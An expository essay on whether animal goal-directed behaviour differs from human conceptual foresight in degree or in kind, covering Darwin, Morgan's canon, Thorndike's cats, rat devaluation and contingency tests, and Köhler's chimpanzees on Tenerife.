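# Goal-directed behaviour in animals and conceptual foresight in humans: a difference of degree or of kind?

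## The question and the terms it is asked in

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of both animals and people, have argued since Darwin's time about how closely the purposeful behaviour of animals resembles human planning. A chimpanzee that sees a banana out of reach beyond its cage may rake it in with a stick, as Wolfgang Köhler watched captive chimpanzees do on Tenerife in the 1910s. A person may cut a digging stick this afternoon because she means to dig up roots next week. Both use a tool to get food, but the person cannot see the roots, may not be hungry, and has no immediate use for the stick. Psychologists disagree about whether she has more of an ability that the chimpanzee also has, or an ability that the chimpanzee lacks.

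Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that an agent performs because it currently wants a result and represents the behaviour as producing it. For example, someone walks to the tap because she is thirsty and expects the tap to give water. Without both the want and the expectation, she would not go. By contrast, a situation triggers a habit because the same behaviour was rewarded there before, whether or not the agent still wants the result. For example, a driver who means to go to the shops on a Saturday may turn towards the office out of habit.

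Means-end reasoning is choosing an action by working out that it leads to a wanted result. A man locked out of his house reasons in this way when he remembers that his neighbour keeps a spare key and so rings the neighbour's bell. The thirsty woman need not reason in this way, because she has known for years what taps do. Her walk can be goal-directed without her working anything out afresh.

Foresight means representing a future situation and acting now because of it. A person shows foresight if she cuts a digging stick because she has next week's digging in mind. Behaviour can serve a future need without foresight. A squirrel may bury nuts in its first autumn, before it has experienced a winter, so storing food does not by itself show that an animal is anticipating winter.

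The philosopher Mortimer Adler (1966) gave usable definitions of difference in degree and difference in kind in *Man and brute*, a lecture at the University of Chicago. Two things differ in degree when both have the same trait and one has more of it. They differ in kind when one has a trait that the other lacks entirely. A hare and a tortoise differ in degree as runners, while a hen and a cow differ in kind because only the hen lays eggs. The definitions apply only once a trait is named, and much of the disagreement comes from people naming different ones. The chimpanzee and the woman with the digging stick might differ only in degree as tool users and still differ in kind in some other respect.

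### Darwin's claim and Morgan's rule

Charles Darwin gave the dispute its wording when he wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, "great as it is, is certainly one of degree and not ..." He accepted that the gap was wide. Just before that sentence, he imagined an ape able to judge its own case fairly. The ape would claim that it could plan to plunder a garden and break nuts with stones, but would admit that the thought of shaping a stone into a tool was beyond it.

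Darwin thought the difference between human and animal minds was one of degree because animals also show memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and even reason, often in a rudimentary form and sometimes in a well-developed one. His theory of descent gave him a further motive. If human mental powers were wholly unlike those of any other animal, it would be hard to believe that they had developed by small steps.

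In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin concedes that self-consciousness or abstraction may belong to humans alone. He suggests that such powers are by-products of other highly advanced faculties, which themselves result mostly from the long use of a developed language. Later writers have had to deal with this concession. Under Adler's definition, a power that one party has and the other lacks altogether is a difference in kind, whatever brought it about. The concession is therefore consistent with Darwin's main claim only if "kind" means something stronger than this definition. Adler saw the difficulty and called a difference in kind superficial if it rests on an underlying difference of degree, such as one in the size and complexity of the brain.

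The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan accepted evolution as fully as Darwin did and drew from it a rule of caution, which psychologists now call Morgan's canon. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), he wrote that an observer may not explain an animal's act by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will account for it.

Morgan said plainly that his canon was not a plea for simple explanations, though readers often take it for one. The simplest explanation of a clever animal's behaviour is frequently that the animal reasons. He remarked that creation by decree would also be a simpler account of living things than evolution, and that this is no argument for it. His own argument started from the way faculties evolve. Each line of animals develops the powers that its way of life rewards, so a dog might surpass a human in one faculty, fall short in another and lack a third entirely.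 Every human faculty would have to exist in the dog in rudimentary form only if higher faculties could never evolve out of lower ones, and Morgan saw no reason to grant that. An animal can therefore lack a power completely even if species descend gradually from one another, which weakens the inference from Darwin's biology to his claim about minds.

People who cite Morgan's canon tend to forget the proviso he added. Under it, we can explain a particular act by a higher process if we already have independent evidence that the animal has that process.

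The behaviour of Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, illustrates the canon. Tony learned to let himself into the road by putting his head under the latch of the iron gate, lifting it and waiting for the gate to swing open. Morgan had watched the trick develop from the beginning. At first Tony ran up and down the low wall beside the gate and pushed his head between the railings here and there to look at the road, until by chance he did so underneath the latch. He then drew his head back and began looking out somewhere else before he noticed the gate moving. He took nearly three weeks, and about a dozen outings, to learn to go straight to the right gap. Morgan therefore saw no need to suppose that Tony had any conception of the latch as a means to an end, though a visitor who saw only the finished trick would have said that the dog understood how to get out.

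### Thorndike's cats

Tony's story concerns one dog at one gate, and Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, wanted results that anyone could repeat. The monograph that reported his results, which Clark (2019) dates to June 1898, moved the subject from stories to experiments. His main target was George Romanes, a naturalist who had collected about half a dozen reports of cats opening doors by the thumb latch. Romanes supposed that the cat had watched people do it and reasoned: "If a hand can do it, why not a paw?" In *Animal Intelligence*, which reprints the monograph, Thorndike (1911) objected that the one cat that claws at a doorknob gets into the books, while nobody writes to a professor about the thousands that sit helplessly yowling at closed doors.

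Thorndike put hungry cats, most of them less than a year old, one at a time into slatted wooden boxes about 20 inches long, with food in sight outside. The door opened if the cat did something simple, such as pulling a wire loop, turning a wooden button or pressing a lever. He timed how long each cat took to get out, let it eat, and put it back. A cat new to the box would squeeze at the gaps, bite the bars and claw at anything within reach until it struck the loop or the button by accident.

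In the box with a loop at the front, the animal Thorndike numbered 12 took 160 seconds to escape on its first trial, then 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds on the next four. From the sixteenth trial onwards it never needed more than 10 seconds, and it took 7 on the twenty-fourth and last. Thorndike explained the fall by saying that the pleasure of success "stamped in" the movement that had worked, while the useless movements died away. Eventually the sight of the box's interior set off the right movement at once.

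Associative learning is learning through links between stimuli, responses and rewards, without reasoning about why they go together. Psychologists distinguish two common forms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes. In classical conditioning, one stimulus comes to stand in for another, so a dog that has often heard a bell just before being fed will salivate at the bell. In operant conditioning, the consequences of a behaviour make it more or less frequent. The encyclopedia gives the example of a cat in a puzzle box.

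Thorndike opened the door of one box whenever the cat inside licked itself or, for other cats, whenever it scratched. Nothing about licking explains why a door should open, but the cats learned to do it anyway. Over time the lick shrank to a turn of the head with a flick or two of the tongue. When this feeble lick failed to open the door, the cat did not immediately try again, although it would have done so after pressing a latch without success. Thorndike did not know why, and a pure stamping-in account gives no obvious reason for the difference.

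Thorndike asked about reasoning in nearly the terms of the definition given above: do animals ever infer that an act will bring a desired result, and do it for that reason? He thought the falling curves of escape times answered the question. Once an animal understood its situation, its times should drop suddenly and stay low. He allowed that an animal might learn a very simple act in one trial by association alone, so he counted a sudden drop as a sign of reason only where the task was complicated. He examined scores of records and found no such case.

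Thorndike's results with a thumb latch supported the same conclusion. Of eight cats he shut in a box with this latch, five got out at least once and three of those mastered it. The other two escaped several times and then failed, which they should not have done if they had understood how the latch worked. Random scrabbling had led three cats in eight to master the latch, and this was also enough to explain the few clever cats that Romanes described. Cats that had not found a solution themselves did not learn it by watching another cat or by having a person move their paws.

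The evidence against Romanes is strong, and there is good evidence that these cats did not reach their solutions by inference, but the experiments give less support to broader conclusions. In one version of the loop box, the string ran outside, where the cat could not see it, so even an animal able to reason about strings and bolts would have had little information to use. Thorndike excluded primates from his general claims and thought that apes probably differed in essentials from cats and dogs.

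How an animal learns an act is also a separate question from why it performs the act afterwards. Escape times cannot establish Thorndike's confident claim that a practised cat never realises that pulling the loop brings food. A cat that pulls the loop out of habit and a cat that pulls it because it wants the fish and expects to get it will both escape in seven seconds.

Associative learning remains the standard alternative explanation when someone claims that an animal reasons or plans. Some researchers accept it by default until someone refutes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes this approach because an associative explanation needs reasons in its favour like any other, such as greater predictive power or independent support it already has. Morgan's canon should be limited in a similar way. A cautious observer can use it to decide what to conclude while the evidence is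 thin, but not to prove that an animal lacks a faculty.

### Three questions that are often run together

One piece of behaviour can easily raise several issues, as a story told by the writer Andrew Wilson shows. Nearly every morning a dog flushed out the same rabbit, chased it along a curved shrubbery and lost it in a drain at the end. One day the dog ran straight across to the drain instead, and caught the rabbit when it arrived. Wilson concluded that the dog had grasped that the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc. Morgan answered that the sight of the rabbit had simply come to suggest the drain. L. T. Hobhouse, a British philosopher who also ran experiments on animals, found this inadequate. He argued that the dog wanted to catch the rabbit, not the drain, so it needed to expect that the rabbit was about to arrive there. Morgan replied that he had meant just this sort of expectation,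 drawn from experience and applied without analysis.

Geometry aside, Morgan and Hobhouse agree on a good deal. The dog wants the rabbit and acts to get it, which concerns whether animals pursue goals. It also acts on the rabbit's arrival before the rabbit has arrived, which concerns whether animals anticipate what is absent. Whether it uses concepts to do either is a separate question. A concept here is a general idea that applies to any number of cases and that the thinker can consider apart from each of them. Neither man credited the dog with concepts. Hobhouse still called the dog's expectation a judgement and held that reason differs from it only in degree, whereas Morgan kept the word "reason" for thought that analyses experience and acts on the result.

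Morgan thought the "radical difference" between humans and animals was that only humans perceive relations as relations and build them into conceptual thought. He offered this as a hypothesis that controlled experiments might overturn.

Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas gave similar answers much earlier. On their view, as Stedman, Kostelecky and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Animal Cognition*, animals share sensation, memory and a kind of imagination with humans. A sheep recognises the wolf as bad for it and tries to get away, but it has no idea of badness in general. Aquinas even allowed some animals a sort of prudence, by which they provide for the future. So a person can hold that animals have goals and look ahead but still differ from humans in kind.

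The phrase "conceptual foresight" joins two of these abilities, but in humans, too, one can occur without the other. Someone may picture the patch of ground where roots grow, and cut a stick because of it, without any general thought about seasons or tools. Another person may think about justice without preparing for anything. An ape that kept a tool for the next day would be evidence of foresight, but would leave open whether the ape had a concept of tomorrow.

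## How comparative psychology defines and tests goal-directed behaviour

Thorndike's escape times could not show whether a practised cat pulled the loop from habit or because it wanted the fish. Psychologists who believed that animals act with a purpose had to say what an observer should look for, and at first they described the outward pattern of the behaviour.

William McDougall, a British psychologist, listed marks of purposive behaviour in his *Outline of Psychology* (1923). In such behaviour, an animal's movements continue after the stimulus that started them has gone, vary when the first attempts fail, and stop once they have brought about a particular change. A dog that smells meat, scratches at the larder door, tries the window instead and lies down after eating shows all three.

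The American psychologist Edward Tolman agreed that behaviour has purposes but wanted to do without the inner striving that McDougall placed behind it. In Tolman's "purposive behaviourism", an observer could see purpose in the behaviour itself. An animal behaved purposively if it kept going until it reached a particular object and tended to take the easiest route there. *Cognitive ethology past, present and speculations on the future* records the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's objection that nobody can tell which route to a goal is easiest without already knowing the goal.

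A more serious difficulty is that simple machines have the same marks. The psychologist Wayne Hershberger built one to follow a chick along an alley. Two photocells sat side by side on a small trolley, facing a lamp on the far side of the alley, so that a chick standing in front of them shaded both. If the chick moved north, it shaded only the northern cell, and a clutch drove the trolley north until both cells were dark again. The trolley persisted while the chick moved, changed direction when the chick turned back, and stopped at its goal, level with the chick, yet nobody would say that it wanted the chick. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2008) gives a living example: moths appear to seek out a candle flame, but an inborn reflex steers them towards light.

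Researchers who study communication still use such marks. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* lists persistence and elaboration among the marks primatologists use to classify a gesture as intentional. The marks are useful for sorting behaviour in the field, where experiments are difficult. But they show at most that an animal behaves as if it had a goal in mind, as *Intentional gestural communication amongst red-capped mangabeys* concedes.

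Tolman's laboratory also produced better evidence than the marks. In one experiment that Blaisdell describes, rats ran a maze nine times for bran mash. On the tenth run they found sunflower seed, which they liked less, and on the eleventh they ran more slowly. In another, by Tolman and Honzik (1930), rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding food. They found food on the eleventh day and made far fewer wrong turns from the twelfth, so they had evidently learned the layout during the days without food.

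Both results suggest that the rats expected something at the end of the maze. However, the rats met the new food in the maze, just after running. A follower of Thorndike could reply that the seed directly weakened the habit of running, or that the food strengthened the correct turns, and that the rats never represented either one. To exclude this reply, an experimenter has to change the food's value to the animal outside the maze, and then observe what the animal does before it gets the food again.

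### The belief and desire criteria

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria that an action must meet to be explained by what the animal believes and wants. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarises them as a belief criterion, which requires evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the result, and a desire criterion, which requires evidence that it wants the result. The belief and desire must also combine sensibly. If a rat presses a lever because it believes that pressing produces pellets and it now wants pellets, it should stop when either the belief or the desire changes.

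Heyes and Dickinson argued that a chick's approach to a food bowl, though it looks purposeful, fails the belief criterion. Their evidence came from Hershberger's (1986) experiment in the alley with the trolley, reported in *An approach through the looking-glass*. Hershberger trained 40 hungry four-day-old chicks to eat from a cup in the alley, then linked the cup to the trolley so that it moved whenever the chick moved. For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. Walking towards the cup drove it further away, so a chick that started 7.6 centimetres from it had to walk 7.6 centimetres the other way for the cup to catch up. For the remaining chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it for longer than usual.

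Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute per trial to reach the cup. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, the chicks succeeded on 94% of trials in one version of the apparatus and 99% in another. When it moved twice as far, they succeeded on 22% and 35%, and mostly chased the cup away. Once Hershberger switched the tracking off, every group reached the cup on at least 96% of trials, so the chicks were neither weak nor uninterested in food.

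If the chick approached the cup because it represented walking forward as the way to get food, it should have learned otherwise after a hundred trials in which walking forward drove the food away. A simpler explanation is that the chick had learned to connect the sight of the cup with food, and that this sight drew it forward regardless of the result. This would be classical conditioning, in which the animal need not represent what its own action does. Blaisdell describes a similar experiment with rats by Holland (1979), in which a tone signalled food, but the food did not come if the rat went to the food tray during the tone. The rats learned to go to the tray anyway.

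Hershberger himself, however, thought that a chick intends a certain view, with the cup close in front of it, and that its legs automatically reduce the difference between this view and what it sees. Reversing the effect of its movements makes these corrections keep increasing the difference instead. On this account the chick has an aim, even though it works much like the trolley that was following it. The dispute is partly about what "intend" means, since Hershberger's chick has a target but no representation of what its walking will do.

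Chicks can sometimes move away from what they want to get to it. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) found that chicks could walk around a barrier to reach their cagemates if the cagemates were well hidden by the barrier and far enough away. Regolin and colleagues added that sights and sounds from the cagemates might still have guided the chicks step by step. The result also concerns only one response in very young birds, which lived in the dark except for five minutes in each hour.

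### Outcome devaluation

Christopher Adams and Dickinson had already published a suitable test for the desire criterion, called outcome devaluation, in 1981. An experimenter makes a reward unwanted and then checks, without giving the reward, whether the animal still works for it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises the original experiment.

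Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then let one group eat the pellets and injected those rats with lithium chloride, which makes rats feel sick. After several of these pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group had the pellets and the sickness at separate times, so had no reason to link the two. Blaisdell notes that this stage took place away from the lever. Finally, the experimenters let the rats press the lever again but delivered no pellets, which psychologists call testing in extinction. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

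Thorndike's theory does not predict this difference. If the pellets had only strengthened the tendency to press, later sickness in another place could not have weakened it. Nor could the now-unpleasant pellets have weakened it during the test, because none were delivered. The rats must have been using some representation of the pellet that they had kept from training and that now had a lower value.

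Colwill and Rescorla (1985) tested whether sickness had made rats less willing to work for food in general. They trained each rat to perform two actions for different rewards, such as pressing a lever for sugar solution and pulling a chain for food pellets. They then made one of the rewards unwanted by pairing it with a mild toxin. The rats cut down on the action that had earned that reward and carried on with the other. A general reluctance to work would have affected both actions, so each rat must have known which action earned which food.

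The same method works without poison. Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to press one lever for a salty drink and another for a lemon-flavoured one, then let them have as much as they liked of one flavour for an hour. In a test straight afterwards, the rats pressed less on the lever that had earned that flavour.

However, rats that keep practising an action long after learning it often work at the same rate whether or not the food is still worth having. Adams and later experimenters found this even in rats that had eaten the food again and found they disliked it, so ignorance of the new value cannot explain their persistence. The action has become a habit triggered by the lever and the box.

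Rewards establish habits, so habits usually serve some result. The lecture notes *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* therefore count a habitual action as directed at an outcome in its own way, but habits fail the stricter belief and desire criteria. Evidence from the brain supports treating habits separately from goal-directed behaviour. According to Blaisdell, goal-directed learning in mammals depends on parts of the cortex such as the prelimbic area, while habits can form elsewhere, including in the striatum and spinal cord.

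A rat can press a lever to get food in its first week of training and out of habit some weeks later, with no visible change in how it presses. Outcome devaluation tests a particular action after a particular history of training, so a single failure does not show that a species acts only out of habit. Humans also act out of habit at times, as when a driver turns towards the office on a Saturday.

### Contingency degradation

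Devaluation changes the value of the result without changing the link between action and result. Contingency degradation weakens that link instead. The food stays as attractive as ever, but the experimenter provides it even when the animal doesn't act.

Suppose that in any second when a rat presses a lever it has a 5% chance of a pellet, and that it never gets one otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that a second without a press also brings a pellet 5% of the time. Psychologists often measure the contingency by subtracting the second probability from the first:

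contingency = P(pellet, given a press) − P(pellet, given no press)

In this example it falls from 0.05 to zero. A pellet is still as likely to follow each press as before, so a habit strengthened by every rewarded press should persist. An animal that represents the effect of its pressing should press less, because pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely.

Rats slow down when free pellets arrive, but they might simply be busy eating or less hungry. Colwill and Rescorla (1986) again used two actions to control for this. They trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sucrose and the other for pellets. Once the rats worked at a steady rate, they gave them one of the two foods for free, while both actions still earned their usual rewards. The rats did less of the action that earned the free food and kept up the other. Blaisdell reports that in some later experiments free food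 reduced both actions, but it reduced the action that earned the same food significantly more.

In contingency degradation tests, rats give up an action merely because it has stopped making a difference, whereas Hershberger's chicks kept approaching a food cup that their own approach drove away. There is therefore better evidence that the rats' lever pressing meets the belief criterion, even though a chick running to its food looks just as eager.

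Neither test establishes means-end reasoning. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that associative theories can capture the belief and desire psychology of human decision-making. On one such theory, an animal that considers pressing the lever thinks of pellets, and then presses or refrains according to how much it wants them. The animal needs a link from the action to its result, which Thorndike left out, but it does not need to infer anything. Behaviour can therefore be both associative and goal-directed, although writers on animal minds often use the two terms as opposites.

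### How a rat learns what food is worth

In experiments by Bernard Balleine, Dickinson and others, rats that were no longer hungry often did not immediately work less for food. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and then reduced their hunger. In a test without food, the change had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had previously eaten those pellets when they were not hungry.

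In what Balleine and Dickinson call incentive learning, an animal learns what a food is worth to it in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state. Until it has done so, it keeps working according to the old value. Afterwards, its actions follow the new one.

Sickness produced a similar pattern. Balleine and Dickinson (1991) let thirsty rats press a lever for sucrose in a single session and then injected them with lithium chloride, either at once or after a delay. The rats injected at once pressed less when they next had access to the lever, but only if they had tasted the sucrose again in the meantime. If they had simply learned that illness follows sucrose, they should have pressed less even without this second taste. Similarly, a person who falls ill some hours after eating oysters may happily order them again and feel revulsion only at the first mouthful.

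Robert Rescorla, an American learning theorist, obtained a different result in 1992 and 1994. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the foods with illness once. Without letting the rats taste that food again, he gave them a choice between the lever and the chain. They performed the action that had earned that food significantly less. Incentive learning therefore could not be necessary in every case.

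Balleine and colleagues suspected that the apparatus explained the difference. In their earlier experiments, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food. After the illness, rats had always pushed the panel less, whether or not they had tasted the food again. Rescorla's rats did not have to push a panel, so pressing or pulling was the last thing they did before reaching the food.

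To test this idea, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, either lever then chain or chain then lever. After a session in which the sequence earned sucrose, half the rats received lithium chloride immediately and the others six hours later, too late for them to connect the sickness with the sucrose. Until then, the two groups had performed the final action at similar rates, averaging 6.9 and 6.5 times a minute. In the next day's test, without sucrose, the rats injected immediately performed the final action less often than the others but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test also performed the first action less often.

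Balleine and colleagues favour an explanation involving two processes. Close to the food, classical conditioning attracts the animal, and illness can weaken this attraction without further experience. Further from the food, the animal acts on the value it has learned by eating or drinking. This accounts for Rescorla's findings fairly well, but it makes outcome devaluation harder to interpret. A rat might work less for a devalued food because the food's surroundings have become less attractive, even if the rat has no belief about what its action produces. *Actions and Habits* (2018) addresses this by requiring that any effect of the changed value depend on the link between action and outcome. In practice, experimenters need evidence on both criteria from the same action.

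How experimenters set up training also affects the results of devaluation tests. *Actions and Habits* proposes that a goal-directed system and a habit system run in parallel and that their effects add together. In this theory, the strength of an animal's belief that its action produces a reward depends on how closely its response rate has correlated with its reward rate. If every tenth lever press earns a pellet, a rat that presses faster gets more pellets. If a pellet becomes available only about once a minute, pressing faster earns few extra pellets, so the rat has less evidence that pressing has any effect. Simulations based on the theory explain why sensitivity to devaluation varies with the reward schedule, the amount of training and whether the animal has a choice of actions. The theory accounts well for the mixed results, but it also implies that a rat may fail the test because of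 the schedule the experimenter chose.

### Can an experiment test one belief?

Colin Allen, a philosopher, and Marc Bekoff, a biologist, criticised the two criteria in 1995. They supported cognitive ethology, which Bekoff defines as the comparative, evolutionary and ecological study of animal minds, and thought that Heyes and Dickinson took too little account of how animals live and evolved. They also argued that nobody can test a single belief in isolation, because an observer can always keep attributing it to the animal by changing another assumption. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets that make it sick may not believe that pressing produces pellets, but it may also still like pellets, or expect the lever to bring something else this time.

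Bennett, in *Reading minds in behaviour*, worries that an observer can defend any claim about what an animal wants by inventing a suitable belief. The same problem arises with people, but Bennett explains how to limit it. An animal's surroundings and senses restrict what it can believe, and its desires stay fairly constant unless something changes them, such as a large meal. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, accepts that attributing a belief predicts nothing by itself, but points out that knowledge of an animal's capacities and past experience rules out many attributions. Devaluation experiments apply such limits, because the experimenter controls what the rat has eaten and measures whether it still eats that food.

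In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) replied that they had never claimed a single experiment could settle the matter. They gave their own example of how a test can mislead. A researcher might expect that making hungry rats thirsty would change how much they work for sucrose solution, find no change, and wrongly conclude that the rats were not acting on a desire. The rats do adjust, provided they have already drunk the solution while thirsty. This effect of experience, called incentive learning, supports the warning that a failed test may mean only that the experimenter changed the wrong thing.

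Heyes and Dickinson were less willing to compromise over the chicks. Allen and Bekoff had suggested that occasional success, on about 30% of trials, might be enough to sustain a chick's belief that approaching the cup leads to food. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the example of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal for food. When pecking began to cancel the food, the bird gradually stopped. The signal then led to food again, and the bird went back to pecking, which cancelled the food once more. It completed two such cycles in 40 trials. The pecking returned because food came when the bird did *not* peck, which is the opposite of what should happen if the bird believed that pecking brings food.

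The pigeon is good evidence against Allen and Bekoff's defence, but it is one bird of another species, and Hershberger's overall success rates do not show whether his chicks went through similar cycles. Heyes and Dickinson also had a more general reason for relying on artificial arrangements, and it is a strong answer to the complaint that their tests are unnatural. In its natural surroundings, an animal with an evolved, fixed response will usually do the sensible thing, because walking towards food normally brings it closer. An observer can tell whether the animal understands this connection at all only when the connection no longer holds.

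More recently, *GOALIATH* has suggested that even defining goal-directed behaviour in terms of belief and desire may carry "unnecessary theoretical overhead". That may be right for a theory of how behaviour works, where the words "belief" and "desire" add little to the links between actions and results, and the values of those results, that experimenters measure. But the tests do not depend on these words, because they measure whether an action changes when its result loses value and when it stops producing that result.

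### A represented result and a represented future

Rats that pass both tests know something about what their action brings about and how much they want that result. In *Making sense of animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley argues that an animal can have reasons tied to a particular context even if it lacks full conceptual abilities and cannot apply those reasons in other parts of its life. She would say that these rats can have reasons for pressing a lever for pellets, though they may understand it only in this limited way and have no general idea of causes or of food.

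Blaisdell goes further and says that an animal "can plan for the future" if it gives up a source of food that is hard to get once it learns of an easier one, though he admits that such evolutionary suggestions are speculative. But an animal can pass the experimental tests without planning for the future. In a lever-pressing test, the lever is in front of the rat, the pellet would normally arrive within moments, and the rat's present appetite motivates it to press. The rat has to represent the pellet as the result of pressing, but it need not represent any time other than the present.

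Incentive learning widens the gap between goal-directed behaviour and foresight. After a hungry rat eats its fill, it may keep working for pellets as though still hungry, because it has never eaten them when full. If it must taste a food to learn what that food is worth in its current state, passing the test is no evidence that it can judge what the food will be worth in a state it has yet to enter. The woman who cuts a digging stick when she is not hungry has judged what food will be worth to her next week. Testing whether any animal can do the same requires experiments in which the need arises after the act.

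## What Köhler's chimpanzees did, and where they failed

A rat in a devaluation experiment has already earned food many times by pressing the lever. Wolfgang Köhler, a German psychologist, wanted to know what an animal does when it has no practised way of getting what it wants. *The Mentality of Apes* (Köhler, 1925) describes how nine chimpanzees dealt with fruit that was out of reach.

The Prussian Academy of Sciences kept a research station for apes near La Orotava, on Tenerife. Köhler arrived late in 1913 as its second and last director, according to Ruiz and Sánchez (2014) in *Wolfgang Köhler's the Mentality of Apes and the Animal Psychology of his Time*. He had made nearly all his observations by the middle of 1914, before the start of the First World War, which Gould and Gould, in *The Animal Mind*, say marooned him there.

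Tschego was the only adult chimpanzee. Sultan, Grande, Chica, Rana, Tercera, Konsul and Nueva were roughly four to seven years old, and Koko was about three. Nueva and Koko joined the colony later and soon died. The animals differed so much in ability that Köhler warned against taking any one of them as typical. Sultan was the most intelligent, while Rana worked hard but was nearly always confused.

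In all the experiments, something blocked the direct path to the fruit but left an indirect one open, and the animal could survey the whole situation from the start. Köhler reasoned that people only start to call an animal intelligent when it finds a way round an obstacle, not when it walks straight up to food.

Chimpanzees go round a simple obstacle so readily that Köhler used other subjects to illustrate the principle. He put a girl of fifteen months at the closed end of a short alley, with something attractive on the far side of the partition. She pushed against the partition, looked slowly round, laughed and trotted out and round the corner. A dog in a similar position ran round at once when he threw food some distance beyond the fence. When he dropped the food just outside the wire in front of her, the dog pushed at the wire and stayed where she was. The detour was almost the same, but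 the nearness of the food seemed to keep her there.

Köhler objected that Thorndike's puzzle boxes could not test intelligence because they hid too much of the mechanism for a cat to survey it. He made the same point about mazes, where an animal can find its way out the first time only by chance. He also thought Thorndike had neglected one of his own best results, that the cats reacted differently to a failed latch than to a failed lick. This suggested to Köhler that they responded differently when a task made some sense.

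### How Köhler recognised a solution

An animal may find the right path by luck, so Köhler used the form of its behaviour to tell a real solution from an accidental one. His hens rushed back and forth along a fence until one run happened to bring them near the end, and then they suddenly ran round it. The zigzags were separate movements that added up to progress only by accident, whereas the final run was a single continuous curve that often began with a visible break, such as a pause or a sharp turn.

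The acts that make up an indirect solution make sense only as parts of a whole that ends with the ape getting the fruit. Picking up a stick brings the ape no closer to a banana, and fetching one from across the room takes the ape further away. Köhler's criterion of insight was therefore that a complete solution should appear in response to the layout of the whole situation, rather than piece by piece through trial and error.

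Insight in this sense does not have to come quickly. An ape might try to grab the fruit, sulk and wander off for half an hour, then solve the problem in a few seconds. Köhler thought the length of the delay was irrelevant and gave only rough times.

The rival theory extends Thorndike's "stamping in" from single movements to whole series of movements that first combine by chance. Köhler replied that on this theory the situation works only as a sieve, letting some movements through and stopping others. The fact that the stick could reach the fruit would then have nothing to do with why the ape picks it up. Supporters defended the theory as more economical, and Köhler accused them of "economizing on facts what one does not wish to spend on theories."

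Köhler's criterion of a smooth performance is evidence of insight only if the animal has not learned the behaviour earlier, because a well-practised habit also runs smoothly. Köhler often could not rule out earlier learning. He knew nothing of Tschego's early life in Cameroon, and Sultan was already skilled with sticks when the experiments began. Later experimenters controlled more closely what their apes had handled beforehand.

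### First solutions with sticks and boxes

Tschego had spent eighteen months almost entirely apart from the other apes, in quarters with nothing movable except straw and a blanket. In her first test, bananas lay outside the bars and several sticks lay inside, close to the bars. For more than half an hour she ignored the sticks. She reached for the bananas with her arm, gave up, tried again and finally lay down. Then some younger apes outside began to approach the bananas. Tschego leapt up, seized a stick, placed it on the far side of the bananas and pulled them in quite skilfully.

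Nueva had been at the station for three days when Köhler tested her. She played with a small stick, scraping banana skins into a heap, and then dropped it. Ten minutes later he put bananas outside her cage. She reached for them, whimpered and threw herself on her back. About seven minutes after the bananas appeared, she looked at the stick, stopped moaning and used it to pull them in. When he repeated the test an hour later, she picked up the stick much sooner, and the third time she picked it up immediately.

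Once an ape had used a stick, it would try almost anything in its place. Nueva used rags, straw and her drinking bowl. Koko tried a piece of cardboard, a rose branch, the brim of a straw hat and a shoe. Köhler argued that an animal with such good eyesight could not have mistaken a shoe for a stick. The objects shared a possible use, so Koko seems to have learned something about what a stick does. These substitutions are hard to explain as a fixed response to the sight of a stick, though Koko also tried objects that could not have worked.

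The first box test involved six young apes in a room with smooth walls and a banana fixed to the roof. All of them jumped for it but could not reach it. Sultan paced up and down, stopped in front of a wooden box, tipped it over towards the banana, climbed on it and jumped. He took his first bite about five minutes after Köhler put up the fruit, but only a few seconds after stopping at the box.

Koko's progress with a box was much less steady. In his first test he gave it a few small pushes while looking at the fruit on the wall, then left it. When Köhler added a piece of orange, Koko dragged the box at least three metres, climbed up and took the fruit, just under fifteen minutes after the test began. A few minutes later Köhler moved the fruit along the wall. Koko dragged the box most of the way to it, stopped a quarter of a metre short and seemed baffled. In later tests he stared at the box,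 sat on it or attacked it, but did not use it properly again until nineteen days after his first success. After that he never lost the solution.

Tschego came close to the sudden, lasting improvement that Thorndike had looked for in his cats. A heavy cage against the bars kept her from reaching fruit just outside. She took two hours to pull it away, but barely a minute when Köhler repeated the test the next day. She also moved the cage differently the second time, so she was not simply repeating a movement that had worked. Koko found a solution that looked just as deliberate, but later could not repeat it. He had either forgotten what he had understood or understood less than his first success suggested.

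### Making a tool to fit

Köhler next gave the apes objects that they had to alter before use. Sultan saw fruit outside the bars, turned round, broke a branch off a small tree at the back of the room and raked the fruit in. Grande, who was older and stronger, chewed the same tree's branches but did not break one off. In a second test four months later, she broke one off after trying an iron bar, a strip of cloth and a stone. A branch is harder to see as a stick while it is still part of a tree. Köhler noticed the same difficulty with the boards of a box. The apes readily tore off a board when a gap separated it from the next, but tended not to see it as a possible stick when the two lay flush.

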